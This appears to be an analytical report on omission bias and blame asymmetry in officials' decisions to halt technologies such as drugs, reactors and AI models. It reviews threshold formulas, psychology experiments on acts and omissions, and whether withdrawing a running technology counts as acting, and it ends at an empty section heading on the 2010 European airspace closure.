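# Omission bias and blame in officials' decisions to halt a technology

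## Two ways to be wrong about a halt

Some government officials can halt a technology, which here means stopping it or refusing it permission to start. A drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market. A space agency can hold a rocket on the pad, a nuclear regulator can order a reactor to shut down, and a government can order a company to take an AI model offline.

An official deciding whether to halt a technology seldom knows for sure whether it is dangerous, and so can make either a false alarm, which is halting a safe technology, or a miss, which is failing to halt a dangerous one. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but given the same evidence, an official who halts more readily will make more false alarms and fewer misses. It therefore matters which error the official fears more. That fear may not match the harm each error does to the public, because officials also have their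 own reputations and jobs to think about. A blame asymmetry is a difference between the blame an official expects for a false alarm and for a miss.

In May 2026, the economics website Econlib published a short version of the common view that officials guard against whichever mistake will get them fired, and that in most of government this makes them more afraid of acting wrongly than of failing to act. Two of its examples are the drug reviewer who sits on an application and the airport screener who confiscates water bottles. The second example fits badly, since confiscating a bottle is an action. Both officials fear letting something dangerous through, which the reviewer avoids by doing nothing and the screener by acting. Two examples can't show whether officials in other agencies also fear that mistake more than blocking something safe.

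### The trouble with "type I" and "type II"

Statisticians have older names for these errors. A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis (the assumption one starts from) when it is true, and a type II error is accepting a null hypothesis when it is false. These definitions leave open which assumption to start from, and writers on regulation choose differently. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, call approving a bad product a type I error and rejecting a good one a type II error. Chaudhuri and Lo use the labels the same way, as does a 2010 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, reverse the labels, so that approving an unsafe drug is a type II error. So does the economist Walter Williams (2018) in *The Food and Drug Administration’s Invisible Victims*, an opinion column that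 makes much the same complaint about the US drug regulator as the Cato article. A reader who compared the column with the Cato article without checking the definitions would think they were accusing the agency of opposite faults.

The swap probably arose because the trades that use these terms start from different assumptions. A drug trial usually starts from the assumption that the drug does nothing, so a wrongful approval rejects a true null hypothesis. A factory inspector assumes that the batch is good. Minitab's *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, the manual for a quality-control program, therefore calls rejecting a good batch the type I error, or "producer's risk", and accepting a bad one the "consumer's risk".

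Sticking to one convention doesn't solve the problem either. Carpenter and Ting equate type I errors with errors of commission, and their examples include launching a doomed rocket and breaking up a reasonably healthy family. Launching the rocket is a miss, but breaking up the family is a false alarm if a welfare agency's intervention counts as a kind of halt. The term "false positive" has the same problem. Chaudhuri and Lo apply it to approving an ineffective and possibly dangerous therapy, while Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, apply it to regulating a risk that did not exist.

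From here on, this report uses "false alarm" and "miss" instead of the numbered labels, because these terms do not depend on anyone's null hypothesis. To use them, a writer must still specify which danger is meant. In 1976 the US government vaccinated people against a feared swine flu epidemic. The Cato article treats this as a case of approving a harmful product, because 532 cases of paralysis from Guillain-Barré syndrome followed, 32 of them fatal. Hansen and Tickner list the same episode as an overreaction to the flu. Both descriptions can be right, because the officials missed a danger in the vaccine and raised a false alarm about the virus.

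### The halting threshold

How likely must danger be before a halt is worthwhile? Let p be the probability that the technology is dangerous, F the cost to society of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A halt does harm only if the technology is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Letting the technology run does harm only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost of that is p × M. The halt is the better choice when the second figure is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

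p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the halting threshold. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. An official who followed this rule in a hundred cases just above the threshold would raise about 99 false alarms and would still have been right to halt every time.

Medical researchers apply the same formula to deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill, with treatment in place of the halt. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, give the example of a treatment whose benefit to the sick is nine times its harm, which a doctor should give once the probability of disease passes 10%. To test whether doctors behave this way, they showed 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of a blood clot in the lung and of leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the benefit shrank relative to the harm, as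 the formula predicts. The support is modest because the sample was small and the instructions for the first case of each disease told participants the probability above which they ought to treat, so they may partly have been following a rule they had just read.

One variant is more useful for thinking about officials. It keeps the same algebra but weighs the decision-maker's feelings instead of the patient's outcomes. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, ask a doctor to rate, from 0 to 100, the regret of having withheld a treatment the patient needed and the regret of having given a needless one. A doctor who answers 60 and 30 has a threshold of 30 / (30 + 60), or 33%.

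Blame can go into the same formula. An official's expected blame for an error is the blame it would bring multiplied by the chance that somebody notices the error and blames that official. Suppose a false alarm would bring 10 units of blame and people would trace it to the official 90% of the time, while a miss would bring 30 units and people would trace it to the official 30% of the time. Expected blame is then 9 for either error, so the official's threshold is 9 / (9 + 9), or 50%. If the harm to society is still 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a miss, the public would want a halt at any probability of danger above 1%, but this official would wait until the probability reached 50%.

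These numbers are illustrative, and different ones can reverse the conclusion. Swapping the two chances of detection, so that people notice 30% of false alarms and 90% of misses, changes the products to 3 and 27 and lowers the threshold to 10%. If people noticed only 1% of false alarms, the threshold would fall to about 0.4%. That is below society's own threshold, so the official would halt too readily. Williams and other critics of drug regulators believe that regulators are in roughly this position, because patients who die for lack of an unapproved drug never learn that it could have saved them.

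So a lot depends on who is in a position to notice. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modelled a regulator who has to be either tough or generous with a company. The company knows its true costs, and the regulator has only an imperfect signal of them. The company lets it be known that it will publicise any decision that was wrongly tough and keep quiet about any that was wrongly generous. Regulators who doubt their own judgment then have a reason to be generous, since nobody will hear of those mistakes. (They can't be generous every time. If they were, a tough decision would by itself be proof of ability, and they would want to make some.)

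Leaver tested the idea on the US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. Commissioners with longer terms, who should worry less about what future employers think, reviewed prices more often when companies' costs were falling. Household bills were also lower where terms were longer, by about $20 a year for each extra year of term. But customers who overpay may never find out, while a reactor accident is much harder to overlook. I would therefore apply only half of the model to safety decisions, namely that a company whose product officials have halted has the motive and the data to show that the halt was needless.

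### When a halt works

The model so far assumes that nobody blames an official for a correct halt. In practice the public often does, because a successful halt prevents the accident that would have shown it was needed. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), an extract from a paper by the economist Alex Tabarrok, gives the example of the Titanic's captain, whom people blame for hitting the iceberg but would probably have given little credit for steering round it. Tabarrok also mentions a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that never came. It never came partly because governments agreed, in the Montreal Protocol, to cut the chemicals responsible.

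To put this into the model, let c be the expected blame for a correct halt. The official in the example then faces these amounts of expected blame:

| | The technology is dangerous | The technology is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The official halts it | c | 9 |
| The official lets it run | 9 | 0 |

Halting now carries some blame, c, even when the danger is real, which raises the threshold to 9 / (9 + 9 − c). If the public blames correct halts half as much as false ones, c is 4.5 and the threshold is 67%. If the public cannot tell them apart and blames both equally, c is 9 and the threshold is 100%. A halt then brings 9 units of blame whether or not the danger is real, while letting the technology run brings 9 only if it is real, so an official who is less than certain of the danger expects less blame from waiting.

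That last case is extreme. Engineers can sometimes take a halted machine apart and find the crack, and a drug that one country refuses may injure people in another. In such cases c should be close to zero, but it is likely to be high where the danger was a future event and the halt left nothing to inspect.

Even specialists with years of hindsight have trouble telling correct halts from false alarms. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms about health or the environment. They counted only four as regulatory false alarms: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third involved real risks, and the science on another third was still unsettled. The remainder included scares that had never led to regulation. They conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

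The count doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A case qualified as a false alarm only if there was at least "high confidence" (67% or more) in the evidence of no harm, so every unsettled case was excluded. If all of those proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to more than thirty. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to an earlier publication of the same count, arguing that its criteria were questionable and labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real".

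Sometimes nobody establishes whether a precaution was necessary. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent heavily on repairing software that stored years as two digits and might have failed at the turn of the century. In the United States the repairs cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and according to Quiggin's *Y2K*, the official evaluation was 30 pages long. Twenty-five years later, the people who did the repairs still regard them as a great success, while sceptics point to the lack of any serious evaluation. An official who halted a technology to prevent a similar danger could expect a similar argument afterwards, although the repairs themselves were not a halt.

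### Conscience, career and rules

Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe a decision Zeckhauser's family faced. His wife had advanced breast cancer, and one option was a bone marrow transplant. Her doctors said the procedure killed 4% of patients and that they did not like to undertake such procedures. When pressed for a figure, they guessed it would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points, which left a net gain of 6 points. She had the transplant and recovered.

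The doctors may have been reluctant because they felt that killing a patient is worse than letting one die, because they worried about what a death during a procedure would do to their careers, or because their hospital had a rule about risky procedures. The anecdote doesn't show which, and the same three explanations are easy to confuse when an official hesitates over a halt.

The first is omission bias, a moral intuition that harm caused by acting is worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Viscusi and Zeckhauser represent it as a weight on deaths that a drug causes. Someone with a weight of 1.5 would only just accept a drug with a 15% chance of saving them and a 10% chance of killing them. They prefer a weight of 1, which treats deaths caused by the drug the same as deaths from going without it. If the halt counts as the act, applying a weight of 1.5 to the false alarm in society's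 formula raises the threshold from 1% to about 1.5%. An intuition of that strength makes little difference when a miss is so much worse than a false alarm.

Blame avoidance is self-interested. An official makes a choice, or arranges who makes it, to reduce their own expected blame. The official with the 50% threshold might believe that acts and omissions are morally equal and still wait, because waiting is personally safer. Other incentives also matter. In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), Tabarrok lists blame alongside short-sighted voters and bureaucratic gridlock.

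An agency's burden of proof determines whether someone must show that a technology is safe or that it is dangerous, and therefore what happens when nobody can show either. US law requires a company to provide substantial evidence that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Even a reviewer with no omission bias and no fear for their job would have to refuse a drug without that evidence.

An agency's record of halts alone will not show whether a moral intuition, a fear of blame or a rule is at work, but each should respond to different changes. If the decision is secret, the fear of blame should fade but the moral intuition should persist. A rule should outlast the people who apply it and change when the legislature rewrites it. Protecting officials from dismissal would change how they weigh the risk to their careers, but would not affect the moral intuition or the rule.

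## Experiments on blame for acting and for not acting

Psychologists usually study omission bias by giving people short written scenarios and asking what they would do, or how they judge somebody else. The participants are mostly students or people paid to take part online, with no career at stake and no agency rules to follow. If they still prefer doing nothing, the reason is more likely to be a moral intuition than fear for their jobs.

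### A vaccine and a salad dressing

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to decide whether to vaccinate an imaginary child with a vaccine that could itself be fatal. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, give the figures for one of the experiments, in which a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and the vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. Participants named the highest death rate they would accept among vaccinated children. Someone who cared only about the child's survival should accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most people answered well below 9, averaging about 5. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

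An answer of 5 means counting a death from the vaccine as twice as bad as a death from the flu. If halting counts as the act, doubling the weight of a false alarm would barely move a halting threshold of 1%, as with the weight of 1.5 considered earlier, but it would raise a threshold of 50% to 67%. But an official who reasoned like the people who would accept no vaccine risk would halt only when certain of the danger.

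Ritov and Baron also told some participants that the vaccine was dangerous only to a "risk group", and that no test could show whether the child belonged to it. The overall chance of death stayed the same, but people became more reluctant to vaccinate. Describing a risk group for the flu had no such effect. Baron and Ritov report that the reluctance shrank sharply when participants learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. A halt seldom meets this condition, since the patients who lose a useful drug are usually not the ones its side effects would have harmed.

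People judge others in a similar way. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player who is about to face the professional Ivan Lendl. John knows that Lendl is allergic to the cayenne pepper in the club's salad dressing. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In the other, Lendl orders it himself and John says nothing. Lendl falls ill and loses either way. Thirty-seven students rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and one rated it as more immoral. In a second story, a witness to a car accident protects the guilty driver either by lying to the police or by telling them nothing. Thirty-nine students judged the silence more leniently than the lie, and none judged it more harshly. The students had seen the endings side by side and written down their reasons, so carelessness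 is unlikely to explain the difference. About a third of them made no distinction between acting and not acting.

Participants did not credit action for good results as consistently as they blamed it for bad ones. In another of the experiments, a runaway train is heading for some workmen and a mechanic can switch it to another track. Of 32 participants, 21 thought it worse to switch the train from two men to three than to leave it heading for three. But when the train ended up heading for two men, 10 participants ranked switching it there as better than leaving it there, and 9 ranked it as worse. The participants knew exactly what the mechanic had prevented by switching it.

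Spranca and colleagues also asked 48 people to play a public health official. A disease had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment removed that risk but carried a 15% risk of its own. A second version reversed the two figures. Across both versions, doing nothing scored an average of 23 points higher than treating, on a scale from −100 to 100. The gap was 11 points when the same people played a doctor with one patient, but the difference between the roles was not statistically significant.

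But the bias rarely changed the choice. In the role of officials, participants rated the safer treatment 46 on average and the riskier inaction −38. Across all roles, they preferred a riskier inaction in only 19 of 144 comparisons and a riskier treatment in 3 of 144. When the probabilities are plain and close, as they were here, most people pick the safer option even if it means acting.

### Replication and real money

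Showing people both endings may prompt them to look for a difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore gave each of 313 American online participants only one ending to each story. They had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Participants who read about an act still judged it more immoral than others judged the failure to act, by 0.45 of a standard deviation in the tennis story and 0.47 in the accident story. With one randomly chosen reader of each version, the reader of the act would give the harsher rating a little over 60% of the time. Participants also awarded victims more compensation after an act.

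Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found nearly the same average, 0.45 (measured as g, also in standard deviations). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be small or fairly large. The gap was wider when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions themselves, which fits the treatment experiment, where it changed few choices. Some tests suggested publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, but the effect survived most corrections for it.

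In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012) tested twelve offences in areas that included property, food and group loyalty, and found the effect for every one.

Participants pay nothing to blame a character in a story, but punishment cost them money in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021). People played in groups of five. One player could press a red button to gain 40 units, which cost a victim 120. Either of two other players could then undo the harm by pressing a green button, at a cost of 40. If neither did, a bystander could propose fines for the player who had pressed red and the two who had not pressed green. The fines took effect if the victim agreed, and the bystander and the victim shared the cost of imposing them.

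Players punished harmful acts more than harmful omissions, but many fined both. Those who thought it equally fair to punish either were the most likely to fine both. Handfield and colleagues suspected that people single out acts because this usually takes less effort. For example, one person drops litter on a beach, while dozens fail to pick it up. To test this, they ran a version with two harmful acts and one harmful omission, which made punishing the omission the efficient policy. Players shifted only modestly towards punishing it. People may therefore go on blaming those who act even when only one person could have stepped in.

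### Why acting looks worse

One explanation is that an act looks more like a cause than a failure to act does. Cushman and Young (2011) compare a person who rolls a ball towards some pins with one who lets a ball roll towards them. People may see the first as more responsible for the pins falling over, and in their account this non-moral judgment leads to the moral one. The tennis story offers some support. Of 26 students who judged John's silence more leniently than his speaking and gave usable answers about causes, 22 said that he played a bigger part in causing the outcome when he spoke, and that this justified the difference.

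The replication by Jamison and colleagues provides weaker evidence about perceived causation than its summary suggests. They reported a gap of 0.21 to 0.27, but they measured perceived causation by asking whether the character understood that the behaviour would affect the victim, which is closer to a question about foresight.

People may also suspect worse motives behind an act. Spranca and colleagues tried to rule this out with a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself. Of 36 participants, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same whether he spoke or stayed silent. Ten of those 33 still thought speaking was worse, and none thought staying silent was worse. Suspicion about motives can't explain the whole effect. It may explain part of the effect, because the share who judged the two differently fell by about half, although the wording of the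 questions had also changed.

A third explanation is that a deliberate omission is hard to prove, because someone who did nothing can say that they never noticed the problem or were still thinking about it. DeScioli and colleagues tested this in *The omission effect in moral cognition* (2011) with characters who could have rescued someone from death. Some pressed a button that plainly had no effect on the victim but left evidence that they had chosen not to help. Participants judged these characters as harshly as those who had killed directly.

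A regulator who writes a memo explaining why a reactor may keep running has in effect pressed such a button. If the finding carries over, inaction should protect officials from blame less than the tennis story implies when their deliberations leave a written record. Officials would then also have a reason to avoid creating one, for example by never asking staff for a formal recommendation. This is an inference, since the experiments did not involve memos or regulators.

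### Choosing inaction to escape punishment

*The omission strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) tested whether the threat of punishment makes people choose inaction, using a game with 225 online participants. One player, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of another player's dollar. If the taker let the time run out, a computer destroyed 15 cents and gave the taker the remaining 85. Doing nothing left both players worse off than taking 90 cents would have.

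When nobody could punish them, 28% of takers let the time run out, compared with 51% when a third player could fine them. In a second experiment, which added the option of an even split, the figures were 21% and 49%. Some of the takers who ran out of time with no punisher present may have disliked taking the money, and others may just have been slow, but neither explains why the share roughly doubled when punishment became possible. Fear of punishment led more takers to let the time run out, even though this was worse for everybody.

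The strategy also reduced fines. In the first experiment, third players fined takers an average of 14 cents for letting the time run out and 21 cents for taking 90 cents. In a follow-up, takers could reach the 85-cent result only by choosing it, and the average fine for it rose to 30 cents. DeScioli and colleagues conclude that people's preference for omissions is a strategy and not a bias. That describes blame avoidance well, but it is too sweeping as a general rule, since the parents in the vaccine scenarios had no punisher to fear.

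The players who had lost the money were less forgiving than the bystanders. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, they rated letting the time run out at 4.4 and taking 90 cents at 4.6, which was not a significant difference. If the same holds for public decisions, an official who fails to halt a dangerous product may get some leniency from the general public but little from the people the product injured.

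### When people blame inaction more

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, dispute the vaccine findings. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the risks from the disease and the vaccine were balanced, and a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. Connolly and Reb attribute the earlier results to how the questions measured preferences. In their data, choices depended more on how much people expected to regret a bad result, and this expected regret led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Few participants mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choice.

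This is a serious objection to treating the vaccine studies as evidence of a general dislike of acting. It is less serious for the studies of moral judgment, which used different questions and which Jamison and colleagues have since replicated. The meta-analysis also suggests that the effect is weaker on decisions than on blame.

Whether people expect more regret from acting or from not acting depends on what happened before. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) told Dutch students about two football coaches whose teams had both lost a match. One coach had changed his team beforehand and the other had not. When students were told nothing about earlier matches, 78% across three experiments thought the coach who had made changes would feel more regret. When they were told that both teams had also lost their previous match, 69% chose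 the coach who had made no changes.

The earlier result also affected judgments of responsibility, which are closer to blame than regret is. After an earlier defeat, students rated the coach who did nothing at 5.2 out of 7 for responsibility and the one who made changes at 3.2. After an earlier win, the ratings were 2.9 and 4.6. The effect of a defeat depended on how informative it was. When an amateur team had lost to professionals, which is little evidence of whether it needs new players, students were almost evenly divided.

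By this logic, an official should expect more blame for inaction once a product has caused an accident, provided that the accident looks like evidence about the product. A crash that seems to be the pilot's fault would be weaker evidence, like a team's loss to professionals. These findings may not carry over to officials, because football coaches differ from regulators and regret can differ from blame. Participants in Jamison and colleagues' replication judged acts more harshly than silence but thought that the characters regretted their silence slightly more.

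Unlike John, officials also have a duty to protect people. In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) ran three experiments that varied whether the people in a story were friends or strangers, and whether one was the other's superior. Participants judged acts such as lying more harshly than omissions such as withholding the truth. The gap was narrower for characters whose role carried more responsibility, and participants seemed to focus on the outcome in those cases rather than on how it came about. An official whose job is to prevent accidents should therefore avoid less blame by doing nothing.

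The evidence for this is still thin. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) complain that researchers have not systematically tested how social roles affect moral judgment. Yeung and colleagues found signs that a person's responsibility in their role changes the size of the effect, but only after adjusting for the small number of studies. In the treatment experiment, participants who played a public health official preferred inaction more strongly, if anything, than those who played a doctor. But they were making the choice themselves, while Haidt and Baron's participants were judging someone else's. People in a responsible position may feel safer doing nothing, and others may blame them for it anyway.

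### Defensive decisions by public servants

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how often they made defensive decisions, meaning that they believed one option was best for the organisation but chose another to protect themselves. On average, the managers reported that 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had been defensive. Four in five reported at least one such decision, and 17% said that at least half of the 10 were defensive.

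The true share may be higher, because managers may have under-reported their own defensive decisions even in an anonymous questionnaire. Superiors also passed the invitation down through six levels of management, and those who feared an embarrassing result may not have forwarded it. However, managers who were annoyed about defensive decisions may have been more likely to reply, which would raise the reported share. Respondents reported more defensive decisions where their team reacted to failure by looking for someone to blame. That fits blame avoidance, but both answers came from the same questionnaire, and a manager with a gloomy view of the office might give a high number for each.

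In a later experiment, reported in *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. Managers made more defensive decisions when they lacked both psychological safety (confidence that the team won't punish someone for admitting a mistake) and an "authentic" leader (roughly, one who is humble and open). An authentic leader made up for a lack of safety but did not help further where people already felt safe. UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025), a commentary on the study, identifies the organisation as a German public administration and objects that the study's hypotheses concern correlation, not cause. An experiment with scenarios can support a claim about causes, but only about what managers say they would do.

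Commitment to public service may not keep officials from making defensive decisions. *The effects of public service motivation, risk propensity and risk perception* (2022), a survey of 144 German public financial managers, found no significant direct link between the two, though with so few respondents it could have missed a modest one.

A defensive decision can be a decision to act. Artinger and colleagues give the example of managers who have already decided what to do but hire consultants to share the blame if things go wrong. They also cite a survey in which 93% of US doctors reported practising defensive medicine, such as ordering scans, antibiotics or surgery that the patient did not need. Battini and Decarolis, in *Defensive Administration*, describe officials who fear personal losses and either do nothing or make a different decision from the one that would serve the public. A frightened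 official might therefore halt a technology or leave it running, depending on which would be easier to defend. The German survey counted defensive decisions but did not record whether they were decisions to act or not to act.

### From volunteers to officials

The scenario studies tested members of the public, so they are better evidence about the public than about officials. They are still relevant to officials who worry about blame, because those officials have to guess how the public will react. A reasonable first guess is that bystanders would judge a harmful act about half a standard deviation more harshly than an equally harmful omission, if nothing else differed between them.

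Officials' decisions differ from these scenarios in several ways. John wanted Lendl to fall ill, whereas most officials who raise a false alarm or miss a real danger meant to prevent harm. Officials usually have a duty to act, and they may have had warnings and left a written record, all of which should make inaction harder to excuse. Participants in the experiments also know exactly what would have happened otherwise, which people may never learn after a real halt. Even among ordinary people, the size of the gap in blame between acting and not acting is uncertain, because the meta-analysis gives a wide interval.

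None of these experiments involved a working regulator deciding whether to halt a technology, either. In most of them, the omission was also easy to identify. John either speaks or stays silent, but an official who renews a running reactor's licence signs something to let it carry on as before.

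## Which choice counts as doing nothing when the technology is already running

Refusing to license a reactor and ordering an identical one to shut down have the same result, but only the shutdown order looks like an act. Baron and Ritov note a similar pattern in medicine, where many people would keep a patient on life-sustaining treatment even though they would not have started it for an identical patient. Since people tend to blame others more for harmful acts than for harmful omissions, officials may expect more blame for wrongly stopping a running technology than for wrongly refusing a new one. Whether they are right depends on what makes people see a choice as doing nothing.

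### Movement, status quo, normality and duty

The simplest test counts a person as acting only if they move. This gives odd answers for machines that stop when nobody attends to them. Some trains, for example, brake if the driver lets go of a handle. A driver holding the handle down keeps still, but it would be strange to say that this driver does nothing to keep the train running.

The philosophers Persson and Savulescu propose a better test in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005). Roughly, people let something happen if it would also have happened had they made no decision, for instance because they were unconscious. An unconscious driver would release the handle and the train would stop, so a driver who holds it down is keeping the train going. The same test identifies the default, which is what happens if an official does nothing. If every nuclear commissioner fell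 ill on the same day, a reactor with an open-ended licence would keep running, while one whose licence expired that night would have to stop.

Another test compares each option with the status quo. Renewing the expiring permit counts as doing nothing under this test, because the reactor keeps running.

Kahneman and Miller's norm theory (1986) holds that people react more strongly to a bad result when something abnormal led to it, because they can easily imagine the normal alternative. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, give the example of two drivers who have accidents on the way home. Most people expect the one who took a new route for the scenery to feel worse than the one on the usual route, although both were driving. What counts as normal can depend on a person's past behaviour, on the situation or on what others do. A halt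 might therefore look abnormal from a regulator who has never ordered one, but routine from an inspector who closes restaurants every week. The theory is flexible enough to fit many results after the event, and Feldman and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Miller never explained why inaction should usually be the normal choice.

People also seem to consider whether someone had a duty to act. They often say, for example, that a mother who lets her baby starve has killed it. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that a person merely lets a patient die only if they were at liberty to behave as they did. By analogy, an official with a legal duty to close a dangerous reactor could not claim to have merely let it run. Persson and Savulescu object that this makes the moral argument circular, because it classifies a choice as an act on the grounds that it was wrong, then uses that classification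 to show that it was wrong. The objection matters less for predicting blame, since the public may reason in this circular way.

### Experiments that separate omission from status quo

Doing nothing usually keeps things as they are, so a dislike of acting is hard to tell from a dislike of change. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the two using scenarios where change would come unless somebody acted. Participants still preferred inaction. They also reacted more strongly to bad results caused by action than by inaction, whether or not the action had preserved the status quo. When both options required action, they showed no preference for the status quo. Much of what looks like attachment to the status quo may therefore be reluctance to act.

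Schweitzer's 1994 experiments, which Baron and Ritov summarise, gave only partly similar results. Participants again preferred omissions when neither option kept the status quo. But they also sometimes preferred the status quo when every option required action, which suggests that the two preferences are separate.

Baron and Ritov then measured both preferences in a study where 63 students imagined being a US government official deciding whether to change a trade policy that affected unemployment in one industry. In one version, unemployment stood at 7% and would rise to 9% with the change or 8% without it, so neither option kept the current rate, but in other versions one option did. On a scale from −100 to 100, students rated options about 7 points more advisable when they left the rate unchanged.

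More students favoured inaction when the result was bad, and more favoured a change of policy when it was good. When the official ended up with the worse of the two possible rates, 53% of students gave lower ratings if a change of policy had caused it, and 25% did so if inaction had. When the official ended up with the better rate, 55% favoured the change and 30% favoured inaction. This suggests that officials can get extra credit for acting well, at least when people know what the other policy would have produced. In a follow-up where students compared two officials' decisions directly, they favoured inaction overall, by 43% to 20%. Baron and Ritov could not explain why the two studies differed.

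### Withholding and withdrawing life support

Philosophers generally agree that doctors who never give a dying leukaemia patient chemotherapy or a ventilator are letting the patient die. They disagree about doctors who start the treatment and then stop it.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* and a later book that whether withdrawing aid counts as killing or letting die depends on who supplies the aid and whether it still needs supplying. People who withdraw their own aid while it is in progress let the patient die, but a stranger who switches off the same machine without the provider's authority kills the patient. Withdrawal can also be killing once the aid is "self-sustaining", meaning that it needs nothing more from the provider. A machine that runs untouched is not necessarily self-sustaining, because it may still be using up the provider's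 resources, so a hospital that turns off its own ventilator lets the patient die.

Persson and Savulescu reply that asking whose resources they are brings a moral judgment into what should be a factual test. In their view, anyone who switches off the machine causes the patient's death by making a change without which the patient would have lived longer, even if it is the disease that kills them. They apply this to Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state. In 1993 Britain's Law Lords allowed doctors to remove his feeding tube, which the judges regarded as letting him die. Persson and Savulescu argue that removing the tube caused his death, whereas not replacing an empty bag of nutrition would have let him die.

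They do not conclude that the doctors did wrong. They think it absurd that withdrawing aid could be forbidden when it would have been permissible never to provide it. If they are right, an official should need no more evidence to stop a technology than to refuse it when the consequences are the same. The consequences often differ, because people come to depend on a technology once it is running.

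### An operator who cuts off power or access

Suppose a hospital relies on an AI model that a company runs on its own computers. If the company takes the model offline and patients suffer, McMahan's argument implies that the company lets them come to harm, because every answer the model gives uses the company's electricity and chips. By the same argument, a government that forces the shutdown causes the harm, because it neither provides the model nor acts on the provider's behalf. Under Persson and Savulescu's test, whoever brings about the shutdown causes the harm in both cases. An official who expected the public to think like McMahan would have a reason to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily instead of ordering it to.

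The answer changes if users have downloaded the model and run it on their own machines. The developer no longer supplies anything, so stopping the model would mean interfering with other people's computers, which would count as an act under both accounts.

The comparison with life support applies only to false alarms, where a halt harms people by taking away something useful. If the technology is dangerous, its need for constant supply makes the operator's position worse, because a company that keeps powering a dangerous model is helping to keep it running and cannot easily claim to have stood by. A regulator who supplies nothing can more plausibly claim to have done nothing.

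Persson and Savulescu's example of dangerous aid applies to a regulator who approved the technology. Doctors start a machine that delivers a life-prolonging drug, and the patient has an allergic reaction that will be fatal unless they remove the machine. If they leave it alone, they will have killed the patient by starting it. Similarly, an official who approved a dangerous product and leaves it on the market allows that approval to do more harm.

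### Permits that lapse and licences that run on

A legislature can decide what happens when an official does nothing. It can grant a licence that runs until somebody revokes it, or a permit that lapses unless somebody renews it. The tests then disagree about which choice is the omission:

| Test | Licence that runs until revoked | Permit that lapses unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| No decision | Letting it run | Letting it lapse |
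| Status quo | Letting it run | Renewing it |
| Normality | Letting it run, unless revocation is routine | Renewing it, if renewal is routine |
| Duty | Whichever choice the official's duty allows | Whichever choice the official's duty allows |

When officials are slow or divided, it matters whether a reactor runs under a licence that lasts until they revoke it or a permit that expires unless they renew it. If a four-member board splits evenly over whether the reactor is safe, it keeps running under the licence but stops under the permit. A space agency's launch reviews resemble the permit, since each launch needs a new decision.

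Ritov and Baron's results suggest that officials would find it easier to let a permit lapse than to revoke a licence, because their participants preferred inaction even when it brought change. But repeated renewals could weaken this effect. A refusal after 20 routine renewals looks abnormal, and norm theory predicts a stronger reaction if the refusal proves to be a false alarm. Feldman and colleagues also describe "inaction inertia", in which people who pass up an attractive chance to act become less willing to take a later one. An official who renewed a permit when few people depended on the product may be reluctant to refuse once a halt has become more expensive.

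If a permit stays valid while the agency considers renewing it, the technology keeps running during any delay, much as it would under an open-ended licence.

### The closure of European airspace in 2010

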